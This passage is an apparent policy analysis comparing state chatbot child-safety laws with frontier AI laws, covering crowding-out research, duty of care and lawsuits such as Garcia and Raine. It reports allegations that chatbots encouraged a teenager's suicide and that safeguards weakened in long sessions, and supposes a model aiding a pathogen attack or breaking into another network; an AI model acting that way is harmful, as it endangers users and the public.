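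The retirement nudge result is the most relevant to AI. The nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, although participants could again choose both policies, one or neither. People apparently reduced their support for the large measure only if the small one dealt with the same problem. So whether a chatbot law reduces support for a frontier law may depend on whether voters see AI as a single problem or see child safety and catastrophic risk as separate problems. If they see them as separate, the chatbot law should not reduce support for a frontier law, but it also seems less likely to get voters used to the idea of frontier rules.

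The order of the decisions also mattered. Support for the nudge stayed around 86 percent when people decided on the tax first. If AI laws work the same way, passing the broad law first would not reduce support for the narrow one, which favors Brundage's preference for starting with the broad law.

In the last experiment, Hagmann and his colleagues found that telling people the nudge would cut emissions only slightly raised support for the tax. Support was 60 percent among people who considered the nudge first and 72 percent among those who were also given this information, which did not significantly reduce support for the nudge. Campaigners for frontier laws could similarly point out that a chatbot law does nothing about weapons, though the chatbot law's sponsors have less reason to mention this.

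Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, looked at people's own actions rather than the government's. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a campaign in Japan asked households to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people there and asked half of them to mark on a checklist the energy-saving steps they had taken. The checklist group was about 13 percent less likely to support a higher carbon tax, according to Kubota (2017), *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time, and opposition grew most among those who ticked the most boxes.

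Werfel's explanation was that people who felt they had done enough objected to the government making them do more. The checklist group also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities, which is closer to what Leicht means by losing salience. But ticking off one's own sacrifices is quite different from reading that a legislature has passed a chatbot law, because the reader hasn't given anything up.

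Later work suggests the effect depends heavily on who pays. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) used a similar checklist with 3,182 people in the eastern and midwestern United States. Some read that a carbon tax would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and others read that polluting industries would pay. The checklist reduced support for the consumer-paid tax by 0.16 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on support for the industry-paid tax.

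In a second experiment, 1,599 people all read about the consumer-paid tax. Support was 50 percent in the control group and 45 percent in the checklist group, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 57 percent among people who also wrote about how their energy saving fitted their values and identity. Across both experiments, Sparkman and colleagues estimated the crowding-out effect for the consumer-paid tax at 0.124 standard deviations, well under half the effect Hagmann and colleagues found for nudges.

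Smaller pieces of evidence point both ways. In a New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties, described in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, reading about individual action reduced support for climate policy in agriculture. In three American surveys summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does Personal Climate Change Mitigation Behavior Influence Collective Behavior*, reminding people of what they had already done about climate change raised support for a carbon tax on companies but did not change support for one on individuals. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, had some of 125 participants take up a new green habit for three weeks, after which they were more likely to contact their senator about climate change.

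A frontier AI law resembles the industry-paid tax, because its costs fall first on a few rich companies. Voters also don't seem to mind the indirect costs much, since most respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported testing even when the question mentioned its drawbacks. So crowding out among voters is probably weak. It could be stronger among legislators, who have to fight well-funded opponents to pass a frontier law. Hagmann and his colleagues suggest that people talk themselves into overrating an easy policy to avoid a painful one. For a legislator, the chatbot law is the easy policy. The study included alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy, and the results for that group are some evidence that expertise doesn't prevent this.

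### Whether one AI worry displaces another

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people forget present harms, as critics of the existential-risk debate often say. Their experiment included 10,800 people, mostly Americans, in three surveys between February and June 2024. One group read news headlines about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. Each of these groups saw five headlines with short introductions, and a control group saw none.

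The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second survey, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the third and largest survey did not find this effect. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

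Hoes and Gilardi showed that attention to catastrophe doesn't crowd out attention to present harms. The substitution claim is about the opposite effect, that action on present harms crowds out action on catastrophe. The results could easily differ, because people already worry more about present harms, and that worry may be harder to displace. One group in the study read only about immediate harms, so the data, which are public, could also show whether such stories make people less concerned about catastrophe. That would still test the effect of news stories rather than laws.

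News stories about present harms may well increase concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI. Concern about AI also isn't the same as support for frontier rules. But if they are right, a campaign for a chatbot law could raise the demand for regulation while the law's passage lowers it, and a study that didn't separate the two might find no effect.

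### Testing the effect of a passed law

None of these researchers told people that a child-safety AI law had passed and then measured support for frontier rules. An experiment that did so would need at least four randomly assigned groups. The first would read nothing about AI, and the second would read about a teenager harmed by a chatbot. The third would read the same story and learn that the state had since passed a law on chatbots and minors. The difference in support between the second and third groups would show the effect of learning about the law, separate from the effect of the story. The fourth would read everything the third did, plus a sentence explaining that the law doesn't cover weapons or loss of control, to see whether the remedy that worked for the carbon tax works here.

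The researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by running the experiment in Oregon, which passed a chatbot law in March 2026 and has no frontier law. They would need about 1,000 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as Sparkman and colleagues found, or about 175 for one as large as Hagmann and colleagues found.

Most people already support frontier rules, so besides asking about support, the survey should ask respondents to rank AI against other issues and give them the chance to send a message to their legislator. The researchers should repeat the questions a month or two later, because reassurance that fades within a week would hardly affect a legislative session.

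This would test only the effect on voters. A version for legislative staff could show whether the people who draft bills react more strongly. To measure the effect on committee time, researchers would have to check hearing records for whether frontier bills got fewer hearings in sessions when the same committee had more chatbot bills.

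## What companion chatbot laws require of a general-purpose model

OpenAI offers its most capable models to the public through ChatGPT, so a law on how chatbots treat minors may also regulate how a frontier model behaves. If it does, the company's staff, the state's lawyers and the courts will gain some experience with frontier models. They will gain much less if the law covers only apps that sell a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend.

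Five state laws from 2025 and 2026 differ in what they require of a general-purpose model: Articles 47 and 48 of New York's General Business Law, Oregon's SB 1546, and California's SB 243 and SB 1119. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

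| Law | In force | Systems it covers | Does it cover a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Probably not |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Systems capable of meeting a user's social needs | Probably |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same as Article 47 | Probably not |
| New York Article 48 | January 1, 2027 | Generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Yes |
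| California SB 1119 | January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | The same as SB 243 | Probably |

### How the definitions differ

Article 47 has the narrowest definition of an AI companion. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines it as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because "and" joins the three, a system must do all of them. A general assistant that remembers its users and discusses their problems may fall outside the law if it never asks about their feelings unprompted. The article also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help. A company that sells its assistant mainly as a work tool can argue that the law doesn't apply,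 even if many teenagers confide in the assistant.

Oregon's law lists almost the same three features, but its exclusion is harder to use. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), excluded software must operate "solely" for purposes such as customer service, education or productivity, and a general assistant has no single purpose. However, its operator needs the exclusion only if the assistant meets the law's definition, and a company can say that it never designed the product to simulate a relationship. The law firm Baker Botts concludes in *Oregon SB 1546* that general-purpose assistants fall outside the law, though it finds the boundary less clear for tools that gain memory and emotional features through updates. That reading deserves some caution because the firm also describes hourly reminders for minors, while the enrolled text requires one every three hours.

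California's definition depends on what a system can do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law excludes a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT can sustain such a relationship, and people use it for much more than work, so the definition probably covers it.

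SB 1119 keeps this definition. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), described companion chatbots more narrowly, as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance. A company might cite that description in court, but the statute contains no marketing test, and adding one could exclude the product that Raine used.

Article 48 in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI that people can write or talk to in everyday language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The definition does not require a relationship between the user and the chatbot. ChatGPT meets it even in a conversation about algebra, because its replies depend on what the user has just typed and on what came earlier in the conversation. The first printed version of the bill used the term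 "advanced chatbot", which was more accurate.

The exclusions in Article 48 don't exempt a general assistant either. The article uses Article 47's definition of an AI companion as one example of what it covers, but it doesn't adopt Article 47's exclusions. Its own exclusions apply to systems that companies use internally and to systems available solely for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help. To be excluded, a system that the public uses for one of those purposes must also be unable to respond on other topics, so a homework helper that would answer a question about a breakup doesn't qualify.

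People on different sides of the debate read Article 48 as covering more than companion chatbots. The AFP report *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (Geo News, 2026) names ChatGPT as an example of what the law covers, and Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) advises health companies to check chatbots that they never marketed as companions. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would include "educational, research, and general-purpose tools".

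Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues against definitions this broad. He objects to the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would keep minors off AI companions entirely, because he thinks its definition would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He would rather define a companion by how a company built and sold it. But he also points out that Raine's conversations reportedly began with homework and became confiding over several months, and that ChatGPT's safeguards appeared to weaken during long sessions. He concludes that the product's category had little to do with the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the definition he prefers. Article 48 covers a chatbot whose use changes in this way, but it also restricts one that a student uses only for algebra.

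### What a chatbot may say to a minor

Article 47 requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It does not restrict particular statements. SB 243 requires a similar notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to remind the user every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

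Oregon's law restricts more of what a chatbot says. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, simulating emotional dependence or expressing romantic interest. The chatbot should not reward the minor with affirmations to prolong the session, or claim to be lonely when the minor tries to leave.

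SB 1119 has a longer list of 14 kinds of conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). These include encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and giving praise that is "disproportionate to the context". The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications must be off, and a child can use it for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. When Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064 in 2025, he promised to work on another bill the next year, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025).

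Article 48 bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, suggest that it has feelings, or imply a personal or professional relationship. It may not present anything as its own opinion, even if the minor asks for one. It may not ask about the minor's emotions beyond what a direct answer requires, or use personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier. Unlike SB 1119, the article doesn't let parents turn any of these features back on. It also has no "reasonable measures" standard, so a single sycophantic reply could be a violation.

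Such a strict rule needs clear terms, but some of Article 48's are unclear. It does not define flattery or sycophancy, the Indian Express notes. "I think you should talk to your sister" may count as an opinion, and it is unclear whether "good question" counts as flattery. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups have called the law unconstitutionally vague.

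The strictest laws can also affect adults. Under Article 48, an operator may provide the banned features only after establishing by an approved method that the user is not a minor, and it can't rely on the user's claim to be an adult. An adult in New York whose age the company hasn't checked should therefore get the restricted version. SB 1119 requires operators either to determine users' ages, mainly from data supplied by the operating system or app store, or to apply most of the child protections to everyone. A company that doesn't check ages would have to change its product for all users in both states.

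### Detection, reports and penalties

Four of the five laws require some response to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. SB 243 and Article 47 require a protocol for referring such users to a crisis service. Article 47 also explicitly requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025). Oregon requires "evidence-based methods" of detection and, if the user continues to express such thoughts after a referral, a further intervention based on clinical practice. Under SB 1119, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must also either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Article 48 has no detection duty of its own.

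The reporting duties are modest. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. Oregon's operators must post similar information on a public website. SB 1119 requires operators to give outside parties a way to report incidents to them, and the attorney general must set up a public complaint system by 2028. Operators must also keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm.

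California appears to have left a six-month gap in its companion chatbot rules for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until July 1, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Between those dates, neither law will require break reminders for minors, though the duty to have a suicide protocol will continue.

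SB 243 and Oregon's law let injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general enforces both of that state's articles. Penalties are up to $15,000 a day under Article 47, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1703*, and up to $25,000 per violation under Article 48. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained by violating Article 48 and any algorithm trained on that data.

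Under SB 1119, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm. A company with millions of young users may therefore face a larger penalty under this chatbot law than under SB 53, which has a maximum of $1 million per violation. A negligent violation of SB 1119 could exceed that amount if it affected more than 200 children.

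### A 15-year-old asks for advice

In a hypothetical case, the operator of a general-purpose assistant knows that a user is 15. On Monday, she tells the assistant that her friends have stopped speaking to her and asks what to do. When she returns on Wednesday with a homework question, the assistant brings up Monday's conversation, asks how she has been feeling and tells her that it missed her. On Friday, she writes that she wants to die.

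The table assumes that every law covers the assistant and that SB 1119's main duties have taken effect. The first assumption is doubtful for Article 47 and Oregon's law.

| What happens | SB 243 | Article 47 | Oregon SB 1546 | SB 1119 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recalls Monday's conversation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Off unless a parent turns it on | Banned |
| It asks about her feelings unprompted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
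| It tells her that it missed her | Allowed | Allowed | Operator must take reasonable measures against it | Operator must take reasonable measures against it | Banned |
| She writes that she wants to die | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, and in an emergency a parent or direct crisis line | No referral duty |

All five laws let the assistant answer her question on Monday. Under Article 48, it would have to suggest what she might do without giving its own opinion or flattering her.

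Friday's message shows a weakness in New York's approach. Article 48 bans replies that promote or facilitate suicide, but an assistant that changed the subject would comply. The duty to refer her to a crisis line comes from Article 47, which probably doesn't cover a general assistant. The two articles may not, then, require the assistant to give her a crisis line's number, although most companies would presumably have it do so anyway.

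The memory ban could even make her less safe. If she had hinted at suicide on Monday, Article 48 would forbid the assistant from using that information on Wednesday, because the ban covers information about a user's mental health and has no safety exception. SB 1119's memory rule makes an exception for information necessary to ensure the child's safety.

### Whether these were the first such laws

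China and the European Union regulated how general-purpose models behave before these laws did. China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public for any purpose, ban several kinds of generated content, such as incitement to subvert the state, and require providers to keep minors from becoming overly dependent on the service. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that distort their behavior and cause significant harm. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, three months before Article 47 took effect.

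The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as about to become the first American state to "outright prohibit" certain AI companion features for minors, though Oregon and California had already passed laws that require reasonable measures against some of the same conduct. Article 48 also regulates ordinary conversation more closely than the European ban does. A chatbot's flattery of a 15-year-old violates the New York law whether or not it harms her.

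### What carries over to frontier regulation

Chatbot laws and frontier laws both deal partly with what a model tells its users. One of the dangers SB 53 covers is a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, which could happen in the same chat window as a conversation about self-harm. In both cases, the company can use software that tries to recognize dangerous requests as users type them. Baker Botts calls this kind of detection probabilistic, so it will miss some cases and raise some false alarms. An official who has learned to question a company's error rates for suicide detection could ask useful questions about its weapons safeguards, but would need different expertise to judge the answers.

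Chatbot laws are more demanding than frontier laws in one respect. SB 1119, Article 48 and Oregon's law all specify things a chatbot should not say to a child, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't specify dangerous outputs a model must refuse to produce. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, for example, New York can penalize a large developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework. If courts uphold Article 48, legislators could cite it as a precedent for binding limits on what a frontier model may do for its users.

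SB 1119's testing rule is the closest match to frontier regulation. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children, summarize the results of its evaluations and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found. Large developers already summarize their risk assessments under SB 53, so a company could use similar procedures for both laws, and the same staff might manage them. The tests would be different, but one method could be useful for both. Hinduja recommends testing chatbots in long conversations because their safeguards may weaken over time, and this could be just as useful for weapons questions.

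The chatbot laws offer limited preparation for the incident reporting that frontier AI laws require. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set deadlines for reporting individual incidents to the state, but none of the five chatbot laws requires an operator to tell the state about an individual child's death. SB 1119 requires the operator to notify a parent and keep the records, so the attorney general might first learn of the case from the family or a lawsuit. A yearly count of crisis referrals would give officials little practice in investigating an urgent incident.

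The biggest difference is that chatbot laws apply only when someone makes a chatbot available to users. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. If a company kept a new model for its own research, none of the chatbot laws would require the company to test the model, protect it from thieves, or report that the model had broken into another company's network during an internal experiment.

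Chatbot duties can also fall on a company that didn't train the model. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on a frontier developer's model is the app's operator and must control what the app tells children. The firm may have no access to the model's training and no way to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The frontier developer would have chatbot duties for products it offers directly to users, but enforcement against the tutoring firm would teach officials little about how the developer trains, stores or tests its models.

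## Duty of care: from harm to children to catastrophic risk

Oregon, California and New York mostly regulate chatbots by listing things they should not do with minors. A duty of care is more general, because it obliges a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm from any feature of its product. If judges and legislators get used to AI companies owing this duty to children, they might extend it to everyone a frontier model could endanger. That would be a large extension, because a suit over harm to a child starts with an injured child and a record of the conversation, while frontier regulation is meant to work before anyone gets hurt.

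### What a plaintiff has to prove

The duty of care comes from the law of negligence, which judges developed through private lawsuits. To win, a plaintiff has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means the defendant had to be careful toward the plaintiff. California presumes that everyone has such a duty. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), its courts have made exceptions by weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how burdensome the duty would be, and whether insurance is available. People usually have no duty to protect someone from another person's crime, unless they helped create the danger or have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

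Breach means that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been. The American judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent when its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (p) multiplied by the size of the harm (L), or B < pL. A company with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million in harm should therefore spend up to $10,000 to prevent it. Courts seldom have such precise figures, but under the formula even a very unlikely disaster can justify expensive precautions.

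To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are closely enough connected to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement again depends largely on foreseeability. Damage means an actual loss, such as an injury or a death, so a company that behaves recklessly but hurts nobody is not liable for negligence.

### Duties of care in statutes

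A legislature can write a duty of care into a statute and let an agency enforce it, so that no one has to be injured before the agency can act. With a list of banned features, by contrast, the legislature itself decides what is dangerous. New York's did this in Article 48, so the attorney general only has to show that a chatbot had one of the 12 banned features. But a company could invent another feature that was just as harmful without breaking the law.

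A duty of care would cover the new feature immediately. But the company would have to judge for itself what was reasonable, and a court might disagree years later. California's SB 1119 combines the two approaches by listing the forbidden conduct but requiring only reasonable measures to prevent it.

The best-known American proposal for a statutory duty of care is the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). It would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain foreseeable harms to minors. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), these include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House version has no duty of care and would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" covering a shorter list of harms: threats of violence,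 sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial harm from deception.

A platform could satisfy the House version by having reasonable policies, even if its design made many children depressed. A court could rule that a company's policies were unreasonable, so the requirement would have some force. An industry source told Roll Call that companies know how to work under a "reasonable" standard and that the duty of care is less tested. The Senate bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, said she would not accept a package without the duty. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that both versions would unconstitutionally restrict speech. Neither version would cover weapons or loss of control. A frontier law could therefore borrow the wording of the Senate's duty, but it would need a different list of harms and would have to protect adults too.

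Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 began as a plan for a single duty of care, which the government later split into several specific ones. Services that host users' content must assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate measures against it. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risks to them and protect them, for instance by preventing them from seeing material that encourages suicide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows the recommended measures counts as complying. Even if no child has been hurt, Ofcom can fine a company that breaches its duties up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

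### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

California's legislature tried to put a similar duty on frontier developers in 2024. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

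The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which some critics read as close to a guarantee. To judge reasonable care, courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how its precautions compared with those of other developers.

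In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, although a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted the rules to depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the duty of care itself.

But SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. It left out the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The duty may therefore have influenced the veto more than Newsom's message suggests, particularly since OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the vetoed bill. Another possible reason for the omissions is that SB 53 largely followed Newsom's expert report, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and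 whistleblower protection.

Without that duty, a court cannot penalize a developer under SB 53 solely because its safety framework was too weak. A victim could still sue for ordinary negligence, and the disclosures SB 53 requires might help. If a developer had disclosed that its model might help someone build a weapon, it would have difficulty arguing later that this was unforeseeable.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

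So far, private suits over chatbots have produced many allegations and few rulings. The table shows where these suits stood in early December 2026, with a social media case for comparison.

| Case | Who was harmed | What a court or jury has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A user aged 14 | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A user aged 16 | Coordinated with 11 other suits; no ruling on liability |
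| Tumbler Ridge suits | People whom a user shot, and their families | Most of the chat records must become public; no ruling on liability |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | A young user of social media | A jury found Meta and YouTube negligent |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the company's app, Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, and that its chatbots pushed him to kill himself. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida, rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing the suit, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused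 Setzer's death.

The think tank AEI recounts that Character Technologies had argued that courts consistently dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even when a minor has died. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' free-speech rights, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families suing chatbot companies. But she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-expression group FIRE, quotes that phrase and criticizes her analysis as cursory. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) described the speech defense as rejected "at least for now", since the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

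Conway also held that the app was a product, provided that the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The negligence claim survived too. Florida's broad duty rule, from *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others to take care to avoid harming them. Conway dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, but Futurism reports that she let Garcia pursue the product claims against Google and the app's two founders as well.

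The law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* he also considered whether such suits could overrun the AI industry. *Garcia* cannot resolve the question, because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, before a jury weighed the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

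*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced even less law. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become their son's suicide coach and had isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). They brought seven claims, including negligent design and negligent failure to warn. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing the death, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also blamed misuse and unforeseeable use, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

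On February 3, 2026, a judge combined *Raine* with 11 other suits for joint handling in San Francisco, which OpenAI supported and Raine's father opposed. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took them over, halting argument over whether the claims were legally valid. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

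The verdict in *K.G.M.* went further than any chatbot ruling. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A chatbot plaintiff can cite the verdict as evidence that jurors will blame a product's design, though a jury verdict sets no legal precedent.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

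Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who had never used the model that caused it. Lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise the problem of harm to non-users on a smaller scale. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but did not tell the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports 41 suits by survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

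In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that the company also denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's credible threats. That duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a particular woman. If even a therapist's duty depends on an identifiable victim, it will be hard to extend it to a company whose user might harm anyone.

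The plaintiffs can try to avoid this problem by arguing that OpenAI helped create the danger. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the first suits accused the company both of failing to report the shooter and of giving her a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on either theory by early December. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her December 3 order made most of the ChatGPT conversations public but withheld instructions for making weapons.

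In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Much of what a model could tell a would-be bioterrorist is also factual. If courts accept this defense for shootings, frontier developers will rely on it for bioterrorism too.

### The four elements in a first catastrophe

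Suppose a frontier model helps someone make a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, and nothing like this has happened before. If instead a company knows that a user is 14 and its chatbot encourages him to harm himself, his parents can point to that knowledge, the conversation and his injuries.

A lack of precedent for catastrophic harm would not by itself rule out a duty of care, because foreseeability depends on the general kind of harm and doesn't require an earlier example. Frontier developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, so they foresee the danger. A court might still refuse to recognize a duty to the whole world, because the burden on developers would be enormous and insurers might not cover the liability.

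Breach would be harder to show in a catastrophic-risk case than in a child's case, where lawyers can ask why the company ignored a warning sign or left out a safeguard that its competitors used. With a new danger, nobody may know which precautions work. Comparing developers, as SB 1047 would have done, helps only if some of them are careful. American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, but a plaintiff would need strong expert evidence to prove it.

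To prove causation, the plaintiffs would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without the model's help. The attacker might have used textbooks or several models, and run one of them on a private computer that kept no records. The company would also argue that the crime broke the chain of responsibility. A court could answer that the safeguards should have prevented exactly this crime.

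Damage from a catastrophe would be easy to prove but impossible to compensate in full. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. By Hand's formula, it should spend up to $1 billion a year to remove the risk. But it can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little financial reason to spend more than that.

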